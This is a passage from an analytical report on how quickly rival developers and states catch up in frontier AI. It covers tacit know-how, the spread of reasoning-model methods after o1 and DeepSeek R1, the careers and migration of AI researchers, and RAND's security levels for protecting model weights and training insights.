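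Part of their evidence is thin. Much of what they report about the J-20's engines and software comes from anonymous sources and press reports, and they infer the quality of its most advanced software from problems with simpler flight controls. Their case study also ends in 2018. National Security Journal reports that China now has more than 300 J-20s. This shows that China can build the aircraft in quantity, but not how it compares with the F-22.

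### The dispute over Gilli and Gilli's theory

The political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote that copying specific technologies isn't difficult, and that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology more "lootable". In their article, Gilli and Gilli single this out as an example of the view they reject. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal, and the exchange appeared as Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), *Correspondence*.

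Robert Farley, a specialist in military affairs, objected to Gilli and Gilli's argument on the grounds that China was still ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli answer that being second may be worth little in a contest between aircraft and radar, because a tiny flaw can let radar detect an aircraft. They concede that a weaker side can partly compensate through tactics and electronic warfare.

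Political will and money can speed up development only so much, because engineers have to go through the trial and error themselves. In an interview with Gady, Mauro Gilli responded to other political scientists' claim that a state with enough political will can build anything. He said that China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

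Both replies fit advanced aircraft well. But if Horowitz's remark about commercial technology applies to anything, it applies to language models, since companies develop them for ordinary customers and run them on chips that they also sell to each other.

### How language models differ from fighter aircraft

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, extend their theory to AI and argue that AI won't give countries without an established arms industry an easy way to catch up. They focus mainly on building AI into weapons, but their theory gives reasons to expect that countries can copy model training faster than they can copy AI weapons.

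"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" attributes Germany's success in matching British battleships partly to the machine tools of the time. Factories around 1900 used much the same tools to make sewing machines, bicycles and cars, so a country could turn its civilian industry to weapons. Fighter engines, by contrast, need tools that no commercial company owns. Training language models is closer to the German case, since a company that already runs large data centres has most of the equipment and many of the skills it needs.

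Mistakes in training a model are also less damaging than mistakes in building an aircraft. A slightly worse mixture of training text usually makes a model slightly worse, whereas three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. If a training run goes badly wrong, engineers can return to a saved copy of the model. They can also test an idea on a small model in hours or days, while a new engine takes years to test.

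China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service 12 years after the American F-22 and still did not match it, while Chinese language models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months.

### What a training run teaches

Some parts of a training run, such as choosing the data, are hard to learn from papers. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company filtered its text and removed duplicates, and gives the final mixture as about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent other languages. The paper doesn't include the text itself. A team that copies the percentages still has to decide which pages count as good mathematics, usually by training many small models on different selections. Published data sets have made this easier. For example, the company Hugging Face released FineWeb, about 15 trillion tokens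 of cleaned web text, along with the code that produced it.

Engineers also have to predict how a large model will turn out before they pay for it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) states that the company forecast the model's final loss, a measure of its prediction errors, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted this curve:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here C is compute, c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the rest falls. The formula is public, but the constants depend on the developer's own data and methods, and small errors in them can greatly change how much compute a team needs to reach its target. Suppose b is −0.05 but a team estimates −0.06 from small runs. After a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, the removable part of the loss will be about 1.10 times what the team expected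 (10^(4 × 0.01)). Making up that difference would take about 6.3 times as much compute (10^(0.04 ÷ 0.05)).

Published constants can be wrong as well. DeepMind released a well-known set in a 2022 paper. Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the paper's charts and found that the constants didn't fit it. A developer with its own records of past training runs would be less likely to rely on such numbers.

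Keeping the chips working is closer to the tacit know-how that Gilli and Gilli describe. Meta reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. If engineers took 15 minutes to find each fault and restart, the cluster would be idle a third of the time. Meta kept its own cluster training more than 90 percent of the time by automating checks and frequently saving copies of the model.

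Schneider and Hauser (2024), in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, asked two AI specialists, Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, what a state would still lack if it stole GPT-4's weights and read all of OpenAI's emails for a few months. Wang said it would mainly lack the expertise to run such large clusters, and that this expertise might be specific to the data centre Microsoft had built for OpenAI. That is plausible, though some of this expertise has since become public. In February 2025, DeepSeek released several of the programs it uses to run its own clusters.

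Knowledge of what didn't work is the least visible kind, because companies rarely publish their failures. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of the models it released. If one idea in twenty works at scale, a team that already knows which one can run a single test to confirm it, instead of the roughly twenty it would take to find it from nothing. Experienced researchers take this knowledge with them when they change employers.

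### The test case of reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its good attempts, and that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning before each answer. It revealed little else, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, which made distillation harder.

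If the method had depended on tacit knowledge that only OpenAI's staff held, rivals should have needed a long time to find it. They didn't:

| Model | Developer | Released | Days after o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
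| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

These are release dates, and the earliest models in the table were previews. But R1 matched the full version of o1 on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, scoring 79.8 percent to o1's 79.2.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 explains the method. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a simple program gives each answer a reward r, such as 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

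advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training an experimental version, R1-Zero, in this way raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 71.0 percent without any worked solutions to imitate.

The paper also reports two approaches that failed. One rewarded individual steps of reasoning, and the other searched through possible solutions as a chess program searches through moves. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, but not the training problems, the training code or the text used to train V3, the model R1 was built on. A version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 added details of the data and costs.

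Outsiders soon found that DeepSeek's published account was incomplete. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect for less than $30 in a small model that learned a number puzzle, but strong results at a larger scale were harder to get. Yu and colleagues, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, applied DeepSeek's published formula to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and scored 30 on AIME, well below the 47 DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. *DAPO* (March 2025) describes several changes that raised their score to 50.

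Their largest single gain, from 42 to 50, came from leaving out problems for which the model's answers were all right or all wrong. Under the formula, when every answer in a group gets the same reward, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Designing reinforcement learning tasks mostly means finding problems at the right difficulty and replacing them as the model improves. DeepSeek may have known this technique or an equivalent, but it didn't recommend it in its paper.

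So, as in the sapphire case, the paper left out know-how that made a large difference. But Yu and colleagues recovered enough of it to beat DeepSeek's score in 57 days, without visiting DeepSeek, and then published their code so that others would not have to recover it themselves.

DeepSeek was also unusually well prepared, and already had what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity. It had published the formula in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and already had a strong base model to train. The release may have helped DeepSeek mainly by showing that the approach was worth a large investment.

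Mistral, a French company, is an example of a developer outside the United States and China. In June 2025, 141 days after DeepSeek released R1, Mistral released Magistral Medium, which scored 73.6 percent on AIME 2024. Mistral used reinforcement learning without training the model on another reasoning model's answers. The result was respectable, but it came nine months after o1-preview and was below R1's score, even though DeepSeek had published its training method.

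Abilities have kept spreading at about this speed. GLM-5.3 learned to build complete exploits about five months after Mythos Preview did, although Anthropic had not published how it trained Mythos Preview.

### Developers with chips that stayed behind

If know-how didn't matter, developers with similar numbers of chips would produce similar models. The United Arab Emirates offers an early counterexample. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model, in September 2023. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the compute used for Falcon and for Meta's Llama 2 was:

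Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion = 3.8 × 10^24

Llama 2: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23

The UAE's Falcon took 4.5 times as much compute to train as Meta's Llama 2 and scored 68.7 on Hugging Face's ranking of open models, against Llama 2's 67.4. The ranking averages multiple-choice tests, which don't measure everything, so it may understate Falcon's advantage. Still, the UAE had paid for the chips and got a model little better than the one Meta was giving away.

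Meta itself later fell behind. It had far more chips than DeepSeek, yet it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 without a reasoning version, more than ten weeks after DeepSeek had published its method for building one. Meta responded by investing about $14 billion in Scale AI, a data company, and offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Amazon's Ergo likewise trailed Moonshot's best model, although Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot.

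These cases suggest that chips aren't sufficient, but they don't prove that tacit knowledge was the missing part. Meta and Amazon use many of their chips for other purposes, and managers may have chosen the wrong projects or wanted a cheaper model. A year earlier, Meta was only 71 days behind with Llama 3.1, so it must have had the basic skills then. It may have lost some of them as people left, or found that the next step needed different ones.

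### Copying a method and finding the next one

The main objection to the whole argument is that software is easier to copy than a jet engine. A stolen file of weights works exactly as well as the original on any suitable chips, while the F-22's flight software would be useless in an aircraft of a different shape. Many of the best ideas are also short. DeepSeek's formula fits on one line, and the idea of leaving out uninformative problems takes one sentence to explain. Wang thought valuable ideas always leaked, mostly because people in San Francisco talk at parties and change jobs.

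Fanelli replied that followers can copy a product without copying the process that led to it, as the Soviet Union did with American computer chips. They then fall behind again as soon as the leader improves the product. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so anyone who stole it in 2024 would have had a two-year-old model. No single document contains everything a developer needs to keep up, which includes people who can choose promising experiments, notice when a small result is misleading and run the large clusters, as well as managers who give them enough compute.

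Wang and Fanelli also used this reasoning to predict that open models would have great trouble matching GPT-4, and Wang thought the gap was widening. By the time the interview appeared in August 2024, Meta had already released its open model Llama 3.1. They were right that organisations matter, but underestimated how many others could do the same work.

China now has several of them. DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning formula before o1 existed, and Moonshot came up with Kimi K3's more efficient design. Chinese developers could still be somewhat less skilled on average, and the lag formula gives a rough limit on how much. If methods improve quickly and distillation helps, the chip gap predicts a lag of only three months. Chinese methods would then have to be about 2.7 times less efficient than American ones to produce the observed lag of seven months. If methods improve more slowly,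 the chip gap alone explains the whole lag.

Know-how is a much greater obstacle for states that have no such organisation. They can download R1, read how DeepSeek trained it and use Yu and colleagues' code, but they would need experienced people to work out what to do next. With enough money, hiring those people can be quick. Elon Musk's company xAI, whose founding team included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, launched publicly in July 2023 and released Grok 3, a model close to the frontier, 19 months later.

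## Where AI researchers are trained and where they work

A state that lacks experienced model builders can train its own, hire them from other countries or persuade its expatriates to come home. Training takes the longest. Two studies of the people who built DeepSeek's models provide the best-known evidence that China does not rely on US universities and companies for this training, contrary to what many Americans assumed until recently.

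### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up all 223 researchers named on five papers that DeepSeek published between January 2024 and early 2025, including the V3 and R1 papers. They used OpenAlex, a free database of research publications. Researchers usually list their university or employer on each paper, so a person's publications in date order give a rough history of where they studied and worked. Zegart and Johnston found profiles for 211 of the researchers and affiliations for 201, and grouped them by the countries where they had studied or worked.

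In June 2026 the same two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. The update adds DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026).

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
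| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors of every paper (the "Key Team") | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Among the authors who had worked in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them had left. A longer stay didn't make people more likely to remain.

Zegart and Johnston also dispute the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced staff. In early 2025 the median member of the Key Team had 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had a much higher mean because a few of its researchers were very widely cited. DeepSeek's figures later rose, partly because of the attention its own papers received.

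They conclude that the United States has two separate problems: its universities train researchers who then leave the country, and China now produces frontier researchers who never needed to come to the United States.

### What the author lists leave out

The 70.3 percent figure comes from a sample of only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers, so it does not measure how often Chinese researchers leave the United States. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America, 900 stay, and 50 of the 100 who go home join DeepSeek. In a sample drawn from DeepSeek's papers, all 50 would have returned to China, even though the United States had kept 90 percent of the Chinese researchers it trained.

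OpenAlex also confuses people who share a name. The US institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and Creative Commons, which are unlikely to have employed DeepSeek's engineers. Two of the long-stay researchers the study singles out, Minghua Zhang of Stony Brook University and Zhenda Xie of UCLA, appear to be a climate scientist and a specialist in quantum optics. The study also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, whereas published profiles describe a career spent in China.

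Mistakes like these mostly give people foreign affiliations they never had, so the true share of purely Chinese careers is probably above 53.5 percent. They also cast doubt on the finding that the 80 authors with US ties are the most accomplished, with an average of 4,108 citations, since some of those citations may belong to other people.

Another 85 authors have no known affiliation. The share who had worked only in China would be 65 percent if all 85 had done so and 41 percent if none had. The higher figure is more plausible, because the authors without affiliations in the 2025 study had published very little and were probably junior.

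An author list is weak evidence of who had the important ideas. DeepSeek credited 148 people on V3 for research and engineering, 30 for labelling data and 17 for business and compliance. The unchanged Key Team also doesn't prove that nobody left, because DeepSeek keeps crediting people after they leave. One of the 31, Luo Fuli, announced a move to the electronics company Xiaomi in November 2025, before the last two papers came out.

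Researchers whose whole careers have been in China can also have been trained partly by an American company. Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, did a doctorate run jointly by Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing.

DeepSeek still shows that China can staff a developer close to the frontier mostly with people it trained itself. But DeepSeek is one company, and it is known for hiring from Chinese universities. Chinese AI still benefits from people who trained in America, even if it no longer depends on them. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 after internships at Google and Meta. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that Apple wanted to hire Yang, but he returned to China to start a company.

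### The 89 percent fall in arrivals

*Research and Development* (2026), a summary by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. Fortune (2026) suggests that China's progress may be one cause. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the fall as a sign that the United States is especially vulnerable to losing talent.

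The 89 percent drop is probably in net arrivals, which can fall much faster than arrivals do. The full report, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), measures movement as net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures, and the summary shows the 89 percent next to a chart of net flow. If 600 people arrive and 364 leave, the net gain is 236. If arrivals then halve to 300 and departures fall to 274, the net gain is 26, which is 89 percent lower. Stanford HAI finds that both arrivals and departures are declining.

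US net flow is small relative to the 220,520 people the data set counts in the United States. It averaged 324.6 people at its peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. These appear to be monthly figures, since the chart shows a 12-month rolling average and its 2025 values are all multiples of one-twelfth. The annual gain would then be about 3,900 people in the peak year and 312 in 2025, or 0.14 percent of the US total. One year of low net flow hardly affects that total, but ten years at the 2022 rate would add 18 percent, compared with 1.4 percent at the 2025 rate.

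The Next Web (2026) misreads the claim to mean that 80 percent of the decline happened in the last year. If the 2017 figure is 100, the 2025 figure is 11, and an 80 percent fall in the last year means the 2024 figure was 55. The last year therefore accounts for 44 of the 89 points lost, or about half.

A larger problem is that the data leave out talent in China. They come from Zeki Data, a British company, and can't be used to count researchers moving between the United States and China. Stanford HAI's statement that America has more AI talent than any other country therefore doesn't compare America with its main rival. The data also include people in fields such as medical AI and computer vision, most of whom have never trained a frontier model.

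### Where the top researchers work

The share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to a study by the think tank Carnegie China reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), study co-author Damien Ma attributes the shift partly to the strength of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and partly to conditions that push researchers out of the United States.

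Ma's earlier studies counted researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. If the new study used the same method, it would miss many researchers at companies that publish little, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the American decline could then reflect secrecy rather than researchers leaving. Even so, a change this large in three years is hard to explain without real growth in China.

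That growth has come mostly from Chinese researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one researcher had moved from the United States to China. China can draw on a very large number of its own people, while the United States can recruit from almost everywhere, including China.

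### Pay and moves between companies

Most of the AI researchers' moves that make news are between American companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes how Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month in mid-2026. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, lost four of its co-founders in a year, and one of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly returned to OpenAI. These moves spread know-how among US developers but don't change the country's total.

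Even very high salaries cost little compared with chips. A team of 31 people earning $10 million each would cost $310 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in three days. Any rich state could afford that. But according to Axios, top researchers also want plenty of compute, a say in what their employer builds and the chance to pursue their own technical ideas. A government that offers high salaries without a large computing cluster is therefore at a disadvantage, and the best clusters are mostly American.

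Some researchers also expect AI to take over much of their work, so they want to earn as much as possible while their skills are scarce. That makes them easier to hire but harder to keep. Frequent departures interrupt projects and break up teams, and can make the remaining members less effective if they relied on the knowledge of the person who left.

### What a departing researcher can carry

The legal line between general skill and trade secrets is hard to apply to knowledge of failed experiments. A researcher who avoids repeating a failed experiment at a new company has used the former employer's knowledge without copying anything. California, where most American frontier developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, while Chinese law allows such agreements for up to two years.

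Know-how may even pass to a company from job candidates it doesn't hire. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates.

A departing researcher can't bring the cluster, the data or the colleagues, and their knowledge goes out of date. By the earlier estimate, using methods a year out of date adds about six months to a follower's lag. A recruit who knew all the leader's current methods could remove those six months, but the gap would reopen as the leader made new discoveries. To keep up, the follower would need a steady supply of recruits or good research of its own.

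Fewer AI researchers may be moving between the United States and China. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, who expects founders and elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. Senior people may know the strategy, but the engineers who run the experiments often know more of the details.

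### Training, attracting and keeping researchers

The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) lists three ways for the United States to get more AI talent: train more students, attract and keep more people from abroad, and encourage workers in other fields to move into AI. They differ most in speed. A visa can bring in an experienced researcher within months, and a good physicist or programmer might need a year or two to switch. A doctoral place created in 2027 would produce a graduate in about 2032. Zegart and Johnston also recommend better science teaching in schools, but a child who was ten in 2026 would finish a doctorate in about 2043.

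China has the advantage in the number of people trained. The White House found that AI-related degrees were growing faster there, and ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, reports that China's pool of new science and engineering doctorates is larger and growing faster. As of January 2025, the White House still credited the United States with producing a larger share of the top researchers. American universities may find this lead harder to sustain if professors leave for companies and fewer remain to teach doctoral students. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a shift of AI research from universities to large companies, whose offers universities can't match.

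US visa policy has gone against the White House's 2025 advice. In September 2025 President Trump set a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main type for skilled foreign workers. OpenAI can easily pay that for a researcher who earns millions, but a university or start-up may not be able to pay it for a new graduate. The fee therefore mostly keeps out people who would have become experienced later.

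China has tried to bring researchers home since 2008 through the Thousand Talents programme and its successors. Shi, Liu and Wang (*Science*, 2023) found that the programme's branch for young scientists attracted very good researchers but generally not the best. Those who returned published more papers as heads of their own groups than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because China gave them more money and larger teams. China has had less success with foreigners, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants, so money seems to work best on people who already have a reason to move.

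### Limits on hiring and travel

A government worried about losing know-how can bar foreigners from working on frontier models. The US order of June 2026 did this at Anthropic until the Commerce Department exempted the company's foreign staff two weeks later. A permanent ban would close one route for leaks, but it would remove much of the American AI workforce. The first 11 recruits Meta announced for its superintelligence group in 2025 were all immigrants, seven of them from China.

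Some of the people such a ban excluded would presumably work for rivals instead. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who went on to lead China's missile programme.

China may be using the opposite restriction, stopping its own researchers from leaving. According to insiders cited by The Decoder, a few prominent DeepSeek employees have had to hand over their passports. This evidence is thin and doesn't show that China restricts AI researchers in general. A travel ban would stop people from taking jobs in California, but it would also keep them from the conferences and conversations where they learn what others are doing. It could also undermine the programmes meant to bring expatriates back, because they might hesitate to return if they weren't sure they could leave again.

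The United States has more to lose from closed borders, since far more researchers want to move there than to China.

### What other states could build in ten years

Other countries start from very different positions. This table uses the Zeki data, with net flow converted to people per year.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Net flow, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
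| United States | 220,520 | 65 | +312 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 | −29 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 50 | +62 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76 | −85 |
| France | 18,820 | 27 | +1 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 110 | −31 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | 28 | +31 |

All of them have enough people for a team the size of DeepSeek's, but few of those people have trained a large model. Suppose a state funds 100 new doctoral places a year from 2027, 80 students in each class finish after five years, and 30 percent of the graduates build models at home. Five classes will have graduated by 2036, giving:

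5 × 80 × 0.3 = 120 people

If 30 percent of the programme's graduates stayed, the state would have 120 people, close to the 148 whom DeepSeek credited for research and engineering on V3. At $100,000 per student per year, the programme would cost about $50 million a year once full, less than 2 percent of the price of a 100,000-chip cluster. If the state could persuade 60 percent to stay, it would have 240 people for the same money.

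New graduates still need experienced people to learn from and a computing cluster to practise on. France got part of this from foreign companies. Mistral's three founders worked at the Paris laboratories of Google DeepMind and Meta before starting the company in 2023, and it released its first reasoning model two years later. If a state persuades a frontier developer to open a research office, and not just a sales office, researchers from that office may later start a domestic company.

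Within five years, a state that hires a few dozen experienced people could probably adapt open-weight models well and train respectable ones of its own. Within ten years, it could also have home-trained staff. To reach the frontier, it would still need far more chips than any of these countries except the United States now has.

### How many people it takes

The DeepSeek-R1 paper credits 194 people, 18 of them as core contributors, so a few dozen experts may well have made most of the important decisions. But they relied on far more people to build the software, prepare the data and keep the cluster working. OpenAI credited 265 people for o1, which suggests a similar scale. For a state trying to match an existing model, the first few dozen experienced people matter most, because they can direct and train the rest. A team that small is also vulnerable to departures, as Thinking Machines shows.

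Staying at the frontier takes more people, and enough compute for them to test their ideas. Using models throughout an economy takes a much larger workforce with different skills.

The United States and China both have an advantage in talent over most countries, but neither seems to have a decisive one over the other. The United States is better at attracting people from abroad, but that advantage is shrinking, and keeping Chinese researchers out would not stop China from training its own. Although China has more graduates and perhaps more of the top published researchers, it has only about a tenth of the world's compute, so chips are more likely than people to be its main constraint. If China closed the chip gap, America's ability to recruit from the rest of the world would matter much more.

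## Keeping methods and model weights secret

Researchers who join a rival company take general know-how with them, which the law mostly allows. A rival can get more by stealing a finished model's weights or the algorithmic insights behind it. Developers can make both kinds of theft harder, but some precautions slow their own research, and a leader that slows down too much loses its lead.

### Why a file is easier to guard than an idea

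A model's weights are stored in one very large file on a few servers. Most employees who work with the model need only its answers, so a developer can let them use it without letting them copy the file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that the file's size also helps the defender. If a network let out no more than one megabyte a second, a file as big as Kimi K3's (1.4 terabytes) would take 16 days to leave, while a page of notes would take a few thousandths of a second.

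Developers have lost control of model weights after giving copies to outsiders. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked this way in 2023, and a Mistral model did in early 2024.

A company that secures the program containing a training recipe can still leak the recipe in conversation, because insights aren't confined to one place. In RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the most valuable ideas are not necessarily the most complicated. The central idea of the Transformer is short enough to leak through a single overheard phone call.

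Some insights also become visible as soon as the developer sells a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the idea of reasoning models as an example. A small training trick, however, may leave nothing for outsiders to notice.

Anyone with enough chips can run stolen model weights immediately, but the weights are a single model that will go out of date. A stolen insight into training methods can improve every model the thief trains from then on, if the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use it. A state that can't train frontier models would therefore gain more from weights, while China could gain a great deal from either.

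### RAND's five levels of security for insights

RAND published the study of insights in July 2026. The researchers held a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025, then conducted interviews and reviewed published cases. The experts judged which attacks each kind of attacker could carry out and how well various defences would work. The researchers used the differences between these ratings to adjust the levels. The levels reflect expert opinion, and nobody has tested them against real attackers.

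The study lists 44 ways to steal an insight. Most come from the 2024 study of weights. That study lists 38, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 study. The six new ones matter because people can see, overhear or remember an insight. The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away by accident.

Each of the five levels should stop attackers of a certain strength:

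| Level | Attackers | Typical effort | Main additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Private test models; monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices; sharing only with teams that need to know; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal secrecy labels; closed project groups; monitoring of staff |
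| 4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks; shielded rooms; travel rules |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Government-style vetting; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice and cost little. Level 3 is the first that researchers would notice in their daily work. They could no longer use their own laptops for research, and only people on an approved list could see each sensitive project. The company would also screen new staff, watch for unusual behaviour on its network and check the outside software it relies on. The study puts disgruntled employees at the same level as criminal gangs because a solid defence against either takes a similar investment.

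Levels 4 and 5 are much more demanding because a state can recruit employees, intercept their communications and tamper with equipment before it arrives. A company can keep weights on guarded servers, but its researchers still have to discuss their ideas, so the study recommends isolated buildings and limits on travel. Companies also lack the government's powers and records for vetting people. Secure buildings and security clearances take years to obtain, so a developer that expects to need these levels has to start well in advance.

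These measures would interfere with research. Level 4 bans coding assistants that run on outside computers. Level 5 bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most secret project groups, though AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Even at level 5, according to the study, a developer could only plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

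The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. Those from intelligence agencies mostly thought that shielded rooms and similar protections were essential against states, while some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Both sides accepted that the highest levels would greatly reduce productivity, but the study gives no estimate of how much.

### What companies do now

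The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3 of RAND's security scale for model weights. This is consistent with the protections Anthropic announced in May 2025, which are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. A few of Anthropic's measures come close to level 4, including limits on how fast data can leave its network. Outsiders can't check much of this, because companies don't publish the details of their defences.

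Most reported security failures have been simple. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read about its technology. In March 2026 a misconfigured website revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April a group of outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. They could use the model, but there is no report that they copied its weights.

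Competition discourages companies from strengthening their security further. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that level 3 security suits current models, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. Real assurance would require level 5, but the essay advises against any one company adopting it alone, partly because less careful competitors would pressure it to hurry. A government could remove that objection by imposing the same rules on all domestic developers, but it could not impose them on foreign ones.

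### Aschenbrenner's case for a lockdown

In his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for rules to keep methods and model weights secret. He thought that stolen weights would matter enormously once models could do AI research themselves, and that securing weights would take years of preparation. But he believed methods needed protection immediately, because American companies were already developing the ones that would come after simply training larger models on more text.

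Aschenbrenner expected these methods to be worth ten to a hundred times as much compute, and argued that China was likely to stay competitive mainly by stealing them. The United States imposed chip export controls despite the heavy cost to American investors, yet its AI companies protected secrets of similar value only as well as an ordinary start-up would. He thought companies could keep these secrets because only a few dozen people at a company need the important details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms, for example, protect ideas that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour.

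Aschenbrenner replied to the objection that security slows research by arguing that a 10 percent slowdown might hurt one company but would help the country if all its developers accepted it. In his view, the country is better off with slightly slower research that stays secret than with full-speed research that is all stolen.

Aschenbrenner's essay predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. It correctly predicted that reinforcement learning would be central to the next methods and that Chinese developers would soon have them. But DeepSeek had published the formula it used for R1 four months before the essay appeared, and OpenAI disclosed that o1 used reinforcement learning. So in the best-documented case, a Chinese developer didn't need to steal the breakthrough.

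The expected lead also looks too large. With effective compute growing about sevenfold a year, a ten- to hundredfold advantage from methods alone would put a follower 1.2 to 2.4 years behind. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the chip gap explains much or all of that. Aschenbrenner could answer that the lead is short because the secrets leaked, and nobody can rule out unnoticed thefts. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was already getting nightly copies of all American AI research. If that were true, Chinese developers would have fallen seven months behind despite having all of that research, so the current gap would come mostly from something other than secrecy, and better security would have to widen it.

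The comparison with trading firms is also weaker than it looks. Unlike a trading firm, an AI developer sells its competitors a product that shows how well its ideas work, and they can use distillation to train their own models on the product's answers.

### What spying did for the Soviet bomb

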